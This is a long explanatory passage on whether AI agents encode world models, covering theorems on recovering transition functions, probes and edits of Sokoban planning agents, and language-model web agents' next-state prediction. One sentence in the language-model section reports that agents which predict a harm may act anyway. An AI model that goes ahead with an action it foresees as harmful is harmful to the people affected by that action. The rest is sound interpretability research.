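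More tries give a finer estimate. The precision also depends on how good the agent is, which the theorem measures with a *failure rate* d. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. The length, or *depth*, n is the number of steps in the goal, and a bet on m tries has a depth of 2m + 1. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

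√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))].

For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and a perfect agent, this gives √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to 0.1. Even a very unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it maintains its modest success rate over long enough goals.

The bound is less helpful for rare events. With P = 0.01 and the same perfect agent, the error can reach 0.014, more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions even if its choices don't reflect a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident.

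### The test on 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and then recovered each agent's transition function from its choices. The average error was 0.171 with 500 training steps and goals for 10 tries, and fell to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals for 600 tries.

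All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate. The procedure still worked well, because doing well on average seems to be enough in practice.

But the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one learned a transition model from its experience and used it to calculate its choices. The procedure was given only the choices, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but not that model-free training would have produced a model in the agents.

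### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no useful limit for agents whose goals have only one step. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could get one from such an agent's choices either. If an agent only ever has to bring about something with its next action, even perfect choices put no limits on any transition probability.

If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are, so an agent's choices reveal nothing about them. When actions have different effects, the choices can show which action is most likely to bring about a result, but not how likely it is. A robot that goes right when asked to reach C in one step could be in a corridor where going right works 90% of the time, or in one where it works 2% of the time and going left never works.

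Q-values are much more informative than choices here. With a discount factor of 0 and a reward of 1 for reaching C, the Q-value for going right is the probability of reaching C. So an agent that looks only one step ahead can hold a complete transition function in its values and reveal almost none of it in its choices. Long goals make its choices more informative because they force the agent to compare many combinations of outcomes.

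### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Tossing a coin between the two bets gives at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent could do that well without learning about the world. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough, and the observer looks for the point where its preference changes.

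The resulting estimate is less precise. Cifuentes uses n for the number of tries, whereas Richens and colleagues use it for the depth of the goal, so their formulas can't be compared directly. A depth of 101 corresponds to 50 tries. At that depth, with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0, the new formula limits the error to about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't choose at random.

The result for hidden states applies even in a world where all states look the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can complete its chosen bet by moving at random until it has made enough tries. It may not be able to tell when it has succeeded. It needs information about the world only to choose which bet to take.

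Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to encode the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to finish quickly, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. For a robot with a camera, a time limit and a goal about what the camera shows are both more realistic than the goals in the proof.

An agent may not be told which of several worlds it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two of these worlds require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. For example, if the wires to a robot's motors are sometimes crossed, so that "left" and "right" are swapped, the robot has to notice this and remember it. One bit of memory is enough for that, and it contains no information about how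 slippery the floor is.

To recover the transition function, Yamin and colleagues must therefore also assume that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate values for a set of probe goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. This is the earlier requirement in another form. Telling two worlds apart takes much less information than predicting what happens in either.

### Is there a "model-free path to general agents"?

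In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal representations of it. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is "no model-free path to general agents". They are right in the sense that if an agent meets the theorem's conditions, its policy encodes a transition function, whether or not its designers intended it to.

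The slogan is misleading if "model-free" describes how the agent learns, as engineers normally use the word. The theorem allows for the possibility that PPO or Q-learning produces a general agent, but implies that any such agent will have an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues argue that this removes a major reason for using model-free methods, since nobody can avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. Designers might still prefer to let a network learn this implicitly instead of building a separate part to predict next states. The theorem doesn't compare how much data or computation the two approaches need.

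"General" is also a demanding condition. For each transition, the agent has to handle a series of bets about how often it will occur over repeated tries, though the agent needn't be good at every possible goal. The theorem doesn't apply to a video recommender or a stock-ordering agent, because each has one fixed reward and doesn't take goals as inputs. A walking robot may accept commands for speed and direction, but these are much less demanding than "return to this exact position fifty times and slip on at most twenty of them".

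The environment must also have a finite number of states, follow fixed rules, and allow the agent to get from any state to any other. The proof needs this last condition because the agent has to return to the same state for every try. A robot that breaks a vase or falls down a lift shaft can't do that. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about environments with irreversible outcomes, which are often the most important.

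The theorem also doesn't require the agent to generalise. Designers could in principle train it on each bet separately, and its answers would still switch at the right points. The transition function would then be encoded in a collection of practised responses. The theorem is more interesting when an agent chooses correctly for goals it hasn't practised, because it must then have some way of working out what to do.

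Even with these limits, this result is stronger than the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite to claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that the 1970 theorem shows only that a controller which makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing would meet this condition, and it is hard to see what it could predict.

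### Encoded information and used information

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and it doesn't settle what the agent knows. The same is true of P-learning. In Reacher, the researchers extracted the model and trained new policies inside it. The original agent had no way to accept a goal about speed, and nothing in its training would have made it consult the model to pursue one.

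Conversely, an agent can encode more than its choices reveal. If an agent has an accurate world model but plans badly with it, the betting procedure could miss much of what the model contains. Richens and colleagues note that reading the network's activations might succeed where their procedure fails.

If we assume that the agent does well in the real world, the procedure recovers the real transition function from its choices. If we assume instead that the agent has its own model and chooses well according to that model, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. But we can't use the second version to show that the agent has a model, because it assumes one.

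The agent with two rewards shows that an agent can hold information without using it. From its two sets of Q-values, an observer can work out that b leads to Y. If the first reward at Y then drops to 0, as in the devaluation test, the observer can conclude that b is now worth 0 under that reward. The agent still values b at 9, because Q-learning has no step that infers b's destination from one set of values and applies it to the other.

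## Do trained model-free networks predict the future anyway?

Some do. The best evidence comes from model-free agents trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have found future movements of the boxes encoded in these agents' activations, and have changed what the agents do by editing those activations. But other model-free agents get good scores by memorising routes or following simple rules, so we can't tell from a score alone whether an agent predicts the future.

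Looking inside a network can show whether the agent uses the information it encodes, which the theorems on implicit world models leave open.

### Solving more puzzles with time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on this game with a policy gradient method and a critic. Its network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations forward from one step to the next as a memory. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates each set mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. In the most successful version, three layers run three times before every move, and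 each run is called a *tick*. No part of the network is designed to predict the next state.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of test levels, while a rival design based on simulated futures solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not benefit from waiting.

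A table of Q-values couldn't benefit from waiting either, since its values stay the same however often the agent looks them up. So the extra ticks must have done something useful, but not necessarily planning. Information takes time to travel across the board, and a network might use the ticks only to spread facts such as the location of a free target. It would then choose better moves after a wait without representing a sequence of moves.

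Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They looked for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of thinking time, and they asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Perhaps it shouldn't if the aim is to measure performance. But we have to look inside the network to find out whether the agent chooses a move because of where it leads.

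### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions. The predictions don't have to come from an explicit world model.

They began with probes for two facts about each square of the board:

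- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction it will next do so
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction the next one will go

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after watching it finish the level.

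For each square, a linear probe received the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent's memory held there. With 32 numbers and five possible answers, the probe had only 160 adjustable weights, which left it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the board, and these did far worse than the probes trained on the agent's memory. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped a lot with the board but hardly at all with the memory. The agent had apparently already gathered the relevant information about each square into that square's 32 numbers.

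The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. From tick to tick, the paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often several grow at once. In some levels, the arrows first follow an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, although they describe this part of the evidence as qualitative.

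They also measured this more systematically by holding the agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved as the ticks went by. This measures how well the arrows match what the agent eventually does, so an agent that was settling on a bad plan would produce a similar result. But among versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more readable plans also tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time before acting.

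### Changing the plan

Finally, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. Training a probe produces a list of 32 numbers for each answer, describing how the agent's memory represents that answer. Adding the list for "never" to a square's memory should make the network treat that square as one it won't use.

The researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent took by default. They then added "never" along the short route and marked the first move of the long one. The edits targeted the agent's own path in some levels and a box's path in others. They designed 25 levels of each type, and rotated and mirrored them to get 200. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of about the same size with random probes.

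| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the first move of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest itself. In the examples they show, the arrows changed to form a new plan along that route.

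In the last layer, the random probes' success rate on the agent's path averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some random edits must have diverted the agent quite often. Disturbing the short route can evidently be enough to send the agent the other way. The last-layer result for boxes is more convincing because random edits almost never worked there.

### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe

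If the robot in the corridor always heads for the charger on its right, a probe that finds "cell B" in the robot's activations could also learn to output "C next", because the robot always goes from B to C. The probe would then be making the prediction, and the robot would have encoded only its present position. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes small and comparing them with probes that took the board as input.

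These precautions can show that a network encodes a prediction, but not that the network uses the prediction to choose its actions. The Sokoban network also estimates the value of each state for its critic. It might predict where the boxes will go to make that estimate, but choose its moves without using the prediction. An intervention can distinguish the two cases, because changing a prediction that the policy ignores wouldn't change the agent's moves.

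Li and colleagues' definition of a causal world model includes the same requirement. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, also counts a feature as part of a plan only if it has a causal effect on the planned word. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) adds the criterion that predictions should extend over several future steps, since almost any network about to act will encode its next action.

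Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play. The resulting behaviour may then be weak evidence of how the agent usually works. The best check is to find out how the network builds its predictions and turns them into moves.

### How the network stores and extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this for another Sokoban agent of the same design. Each of its three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, store parts of the plan. These can be read without a probe. For example, a high number for a square in a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it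 to the right.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. So the network can store two plans for the same square when one box will soon cross it going right and another will cross it later going down.

The network builds these paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies to every square and its neighbours. One set of kernels responds to boxes, targets and the agent, and starts a short piece of path beside each. Another set extends the pieces. If the "right" channel is active on a square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, and a matching kernel works backwards from the target. The kernels for turning a corner have smaller weights, so a path tends to go straight until it can't.

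A kernel of this kind encodes part of the transition function, namely that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Model-free training produced it, although no one designed the network to make predictions.

The network also stops paths at walls and targets by adding negative numbers that cancel the extension, so it doesn't plan to push a box through a wall. When a path runs into an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative numbers back along it, erasing the last few moves of the failed route so that another can emerge. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

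To confirm that the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from the previous step. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than others, they also tried erasing random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%.

The researchers then edited the plan to try to make the agent take a different action. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the earlier probes had partly relied on channels that predict the plan without helping to carry it out. Some arrows, especially those for the agent's own steps, may therefore not show a plan that the agent acts on. The evidence still supports the claim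 that the agent uses its predictions about boxes, and the researchers found the same basic mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately.

The network predicts whether a route works, but it doesn't seem to calculate the route's value. Each step in Sokoban carries a small penalty, so a planner would normally add up the penalties along each route and compare the totals. But the network's path channels don't store a route's length. The network usually prefers shorter routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks and then suppress the rest.

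### Predictions in a larger game

Sokoban levels are small, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, faced five opponents in games that can last an hour. OpenAI trained it with PPO.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to use the agent's memory to predict later events in the game, including which enemy buildings the team would attack, where each character would go, and whether a character was about to die. They report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game, the network predicted an attack on a particular tower, then stopped predicting it when an opponent came to defend the tower.

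This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results. Raiman and colleagues used networks with several layers, which can do more computation of their own than a linear probe can, and they didn't report how accurately the same networks could predict from the raw game data. They found that predictions were more accurate with memory states from later in the agent's training, so training apparently made more of this information available. But they made no interventions, so the agent's memory may have contained a plan to attack the tower, or just enough information about the present situation for another network to predict what such a team usually does next.

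### Prediction under pressure

If reward alone can lead an agent to predict, it should do so more readily when the agent needs to predict to do its task. Two groups have tested this by removing most of what an agent could see.

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, let an agent see its surroundings only some of the time, a method they call *observational dropout*. Whenever the real observation was missing, a second network generated a substitute from the previous observation and the last action, and the policy received it with nothing to mark it as a substitute. They trained both networks only for reward, never for accurate predictions. The agent isn't strictly model-free, since its designers built in a place for a world model, but whether anything like one developed there depended on the training for reward.

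One task was to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and balance it. The agent could still do this when it saw only one frame in 10, and with one frame in 20 it succeeded about half the time. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely on its made-up observations and tried them on the real task. This worked more often when the original agent had seen few frames. When the agent had seen many, its second network hadn't learned how the pole moves, because the policy didn't need it to.

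Even the useful world models were incomplete. In one of them, the pole came to rest at a slant. Balancing an upright pole is easy with occasional observations, so the model had mostly learned the harder part, swinging the pole up. In another task, an agent collected apples and avoided fires on a grid. A typical world model predicted well what the agent would see after moving down or right, which was enough to collect apples, but not after moving up or left.

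In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train blind agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents could sense only their own position and heading relative to the start. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95% of the time, often by bumping into walls and following them. Agents without memory almost never reached it.

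To see what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a run into a second blind agent and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. Its routes were 85% as efficient as the shortest possible ones, compared with 63% for the first agent. A second agent with an empty memory was 13 percentage points less efficient than the one with the copy, so the copied memory accounted for only part of the gain. The agent with the copy skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through places the first had never been. It could also use the copied memory to go back from the goal to the start.

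The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory. The overlap between the drawings and the real houses averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from the memory of an untrained agent led along the same paths.

A floor plan describes the present, but an agent that also has a record of its own movements can use it to work out where a few steps would lead. In a further test, the second agent had to rely on the copied memory and its own past actions, with no information about its position. It often completed routes of up to five metres. This shows that the memory can be used this way, but because the researchers had trained the second agent for the test, it doesn't show that the original agent did so.

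A network could use the first agent's memory to predict the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but not much further. Many of the large errors came from runs in which the agent later had to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent that could foresee a dead end wouldn't have walked into it.

### Good performance without foresight

Much simpler methods can look like planning. Wijmans and colleagues compared their agents with a fixed rule that heads for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall to the other side. With a hint at each wall about whether to go left or right, this rule always reached the goal, though its routes were only 46% as efficient as the best ones. So a blind agent that reaches its goal may not have a map.

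Efficient routes aren't proof of planning either. When the researchers trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned to take nearly the shortest possible paths there, but it failed every time in a new house. Someone who had watched it only in the first house could easily have concluded that it was planning its routes.

Freeman and colleagues give an even simpler example, which is balancing a pole that is already upright. One can invent a model of how the pole moves, calculate a controller that would work for that model, and use it on the real pole. For a wide range of invented models, the controller keeps the real pole balanced even though the model's predictions are almost entirely wrong. In Guez and colleagues' comparison on Sokoban, an ordinary convolutional network solved 92% of the test levels, so we can't tell from even a high score there how an agent chooses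 its moves.

Agents that can see don't necessarily learn to predict either. Wijmans and colleagues tried to draw floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory was more useful than an untrained agent's by one measure and less useful by another. Perhaps an agent that can see the next doorway has little reason to remember the layout of the house. Or it might store a sparser map that this method can't read.

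Unfamiliar situations are a useful test because memorised habits tend to fail there. The Sokoban agents did quite well. Guez and colleagues trained theirs on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the larger network lost only 3.5% of its performance, while a smaller one lost 18.5%. Bush and colleagues also found sensible plans on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play. Board size was a problem for Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. To get it to solve a 40-by-40 board, they multiplied the weights of its plan extension kernels by 1.4 so that longer paths would stay stable.

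For four days, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five to look for weaknesses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting those its opponents abandoned, and that 29 teams beat it. This is strong evidence that the agent was robust, but it doesn't show how much of that robustness came from prediction and how much from the enormous variety of games the agent had already played against itself.

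The strongest evidence combines probes with interventions, but it comes from a very narrow range of environments. Sokoban has no randomness, is fully visible to the agent and changes only when the agent acts. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Among more recent papers, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies implicit planning in open-ended environments, and *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving policies for their own plans and for predictions about surrounding vehicles. None of the experiments described here examined the internals of a commercial recommender, a bidding system or a walking robot.

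### What seems to favour prediction

Memory helps when an agent can't see everything at once, as the blind agents show. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, recurrence may instead help by letting the network repeat a computation and extend a path a little further each time. But Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a deep network without recurrence, and in a recurrent one that ran only one tick per move. Planning might require enough steps of computation before the agent has to act, whether or not the network is recurrent.

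Prediction is more valuable when moves are irreversible. A blind agent that walks into a dead end can turn round, so it can test a route by trying it, whereas a Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner has lost the level. This would explain why the Sokoban agents encode whole routes in advance while the blind agents mainly remember where they have been. It is a plausible guess, because the two tasks differ in many other ways and none of these researchers compared versions of one game that differed only in whether the player could undo a move.

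The evidence for variety is more direct. The blind agent that trained in one house memorised it, while those that trained in hundreds of houses built maps. Guez and colleagues varied the number of Sokoban levels in training and found that network size mattered as well. After training on 10,000 levels, a small network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. The gap was 6.5 points for a larger network, even though it had more capacity to memorise the training levels.

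Missing observations also encourage prediction, but only up to a point. In a car racing game, Freeman and colleagues tested how useful the second network's internal features were for driving. On average, the features were most useful when the agent had seen about 40% of the frames. An agent that saw many more had little need to predict the road, and one that saw far fewer lost track of it.

Whether a network makes recognisable predictions also depends on its design. In the game with apples and fires, Freeman and colleagues compared two versions of the second network. One applied the same weights at every position on the grid, which suits a world where everything the agent sees shifts by one square when it moves. The other could connect any position to any other and had about nine times as many weights. The smaller network made recognisable predictions. The larger one scored only somewhat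 worse, but its output had no recognisable relation to what the agent would see next. It may have worked without predicting anything, or encoded its predictions in a form that the researchers' comparison couldn't detect.

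## Do language-model agents foresee the effects of their actions?

Language-model agents can often predict the effects of their actions when asked, but they don't reliably do so before they act, and an agent that has predicted a harm may go ahead anyway. A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Researchers had to search the Sokoban agents' activations to find predictions, but with a language model they also have the option of asking it what it predicts.

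### Prediction first, reward later

The division between model-based and model-free agents fits these systems badly because developers train them in stages with different aims. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Some of the training text records people using computers, with pages and actions in alternation. To predict the next click in such a record, the network has to learn what people do in that situation, which is a policy. To predict the page that follows, it has to learn what the click does, which is a world model. As Zhu points out, one network can learn both from the same objective, because the probability of an action and its result together is a product:

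P(action, next page | history) = P(action | history) × P(next page | history, action).

Reinforcement learning then usually trains only the first factor. When the agent clicks, the website determines the next page, so the page's probability is one of the transition terms that drop out of the policy gradient. A method such as GRPO makes successful clicks more likely, but it doesn't penalise the network for predicting the wrong page. Because the same weights predict both actions and pages, this training may still make the page predictions better or worse.

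Pretraining has its own limits. Zhu cautions that learning to produce plausible sequences doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

Language-model agents can also write out what they expect before they act. This text becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the forecast can influence the action. However, an agent might predict well when asked but never do so while working, or it might predict correctly while working and then ignore the prediction. Predicting when asked, predicting without being asked, and using the prediction therefore need separate tests.

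### Asking for the next state

In 2024, language models did poorly at the simplest test of whether they can foresee an action's effects. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded people completing 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. They then showed four language models a page, the correct action and two possible next pages: the real one and a similar-looking page from the same recording. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, far below people's accuracy and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

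In a second test, the models had to pick the correct action from ten candidates, and they did so 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's score rose from 53% to 73% when the researchers told it what page each action would lead to, which suggests that the models were much better at evaluating consequences than at predicting them.

The models failed the first test even though it used only correct actions. A model could therefore in principle have passed it by recognising the usual order of pages, without knowing what any other click would do.

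Newer models have done better in simpler environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the next state in text environments, including household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
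|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training on the task | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

Under exact matching, a correct prediction scores zero if its wording differs from the environment's response. A model can't learn many of the rules of a simulated laboratory from three examples, so GPT-5's jump from 13% to 49% probably came largely from seeing how the responses are worded. The scores without examples are therefore a poor measure of how well the models could predict the effects of their actions.

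An agent relying on what it can see couldn't be expected to match the near-perfect scores in the last row. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the predicting model a full description of the starting state, which can include things an agent wouldn't see, such as what is inside a closed drawer.

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on text games, even strong models were unreliable on nontrivial transitions, especially those involving arithmetic or changes that the environment makes by itself. *MemWM* (2026) argues that standard measures of next-state prediction partly hide errors about facts and rules. Measures of similarity could do this because most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model that copies the old page can score well while missing the one line that changed.

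Small errors matter more over a whole task. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents work inside the trained Qwen simulator, then replayed their actions in the real environment. The replays' success rate divided by the agents' usual success rate averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld but only 0.67 in WebShop, where a simulator would have to predict what the shop's search engine returns. GPT-4o normally completed 29.4% of the shopping tasks, but 16.5% when it planned its purchases in the simulator.

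### Training agents to predict

Developers can add prediction as a separate part or train it into the agent itself. Chae and colleagues added a separate part. They collected about 14,000 steps of web browsing and trained a small language model to describe what each action changed, such as an updated price, without reproducing the rest of the page. At every step, GPT-4o proposed several actions, the small model described the likely result of each, and a third model scored them. The agent then took the action with the highest-scoring result, so the system is a planner with an explicit world model.

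It raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. Another agent, which tried out actions on the website itself, reached 19.2% but took about five times as long per task. Trying out actions also risks doing something that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

The researchers ran several versions of the agent on 200 tasks, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, to see which parts helped. The full agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks. The success rate was 18% when the scoring model saw only the page and the proposed action, which is much like estimating a Q-value. It was 17.5% when an untrained language model made the predictions, and 14.5% when the trained one had to predict the entire page. The gap between 22% and 18% is only eight tasks, so this is modest evidence that predicting the next state helps more than scoring actions directly.

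The predictions were often wrong. Of 50 errors that the researchers examined, 42% involved things that could not have been there, such as products the shop didn't sell.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, instead trained the agent's own network to predict. Most language-model agents learn by imitating experts, so they never see what happens after a bad move. Zhang and colleagues went through expert demonstrations and, at each step, let the agent try several other actions and recorded the results. If the agent entered an invalid date while booking a flight, for instance, the result was an error message. They then trained the network to minimise

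−Σ log p(next state | state, action),

which is ordinary next-token prediction applied to what the agent's own actions caused. This supplies the training signal that the policy gradient leaves out. Afterwards, the network learned to imitate the experts as usual.

A second method had the agent compare its own attempts with the expert's choice, write an explanation of why the expert's was better, and learn from that explanation. Across eight environments, both methods beat imitation alone, and they matched or beat it even with half the expert data or less. Agents trained this way also improved more from later reinforcement learning.

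These gains in task success don't show whether the agents look ahead while working. Learning to predict may simply give a network more useful features. Zhu describes a similar case in robotics, where a system called Fast-WAM learned to predict future video frames along with its actions. It performed competitively even when it produced only the actions.

The standard for a good prediction depends on how the prediction will be used. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that developers should judge a simulator by whether an agent makes the same decisions in it as in the real environment, not by how closely its text resembles the real environment's. This test is similar to value equivalence and has the same drawback for foresight. If an agent ignores a side effect, it will make the same decisions in a simulator that omits that effect.

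### Two mistakes that better prediction doesn't fix

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways an agent can misjudge its own actions even if its network predicts the training data perfectly. Both arise when developers turn a predictor into an agent by asking it, in effect, what a successful person would do next.

In the first, the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose a stock trader has private information and always buys before a price rises and sells before it falls. A model learns from records that show the trades and profits but not the information. It correctly learns that both purchases and sales are followed by profits. When the model itself trades, it cannot predict which way the price will move, so it buys or sells at random. It still predicts a profit, because in its training data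 a purchase was a sign that the trader knew the price would rise.

This is the confounding problem from the hospital's records, in which doctors had chosen treatments using information missing from the log. Researchers call the mistake an *auto-suggestive delusion*. For example, a language model asked who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell was the author and elaborate on it.

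Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the delusion with a 15-switch padlock. The correct settings for ten of the switches were fixed, while those for the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small network trained on their play could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and it predicted that its guesses would open the lock.

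The researchers then trained the network on its own games, including the failures. Its expectations became more accurate, with a measure of their error falling from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it had no way to find out the hidden part of the code.

The second mistake is to expect one's own later actions to be worse than they will be. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. A player who starts with a diamond and later picks a heart always loses.

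Suppose a model learns to imitate the winning games of players who choose at random. Of all their games, 1/8 are wins with three diamonds and 1/4 are wins that start with a heart. A third of the wins therefore start with a diamond, so the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Once it has picked one diamond, it always picks two more, because every winning game that started with a diamond continued that way. Starting with a diamond would guarantee it a win, but it usually starts with a heart because the random players who started with a diamond usually lost.

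Researchers can correct this by training the model on its own games and again having it imitate the winners. Working through the game gives these figures:

| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model that imitates their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round on its own games | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

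Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the original players sometimes tried every action in every state. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds raised a small network's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their measure of the mistake fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the theorem, since it guarantees an improvement only in the limit.

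More data of the same kind would not have fixed either mistake, because the model had already learned that data correctly. It needed data on the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning gives language models this kind of data, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it makes them better agents, though their experiments used only small networks on toy games.

The padlock network learned to predict whether the lock would open, whereas GRPO, a policy-gradient method, changes only the probabilities of the agent's own outputs. An agent could therefore learn through reinforcement to avoid a bad move and still answer wrongly when asked what the move would do.

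### From a prediction to an action

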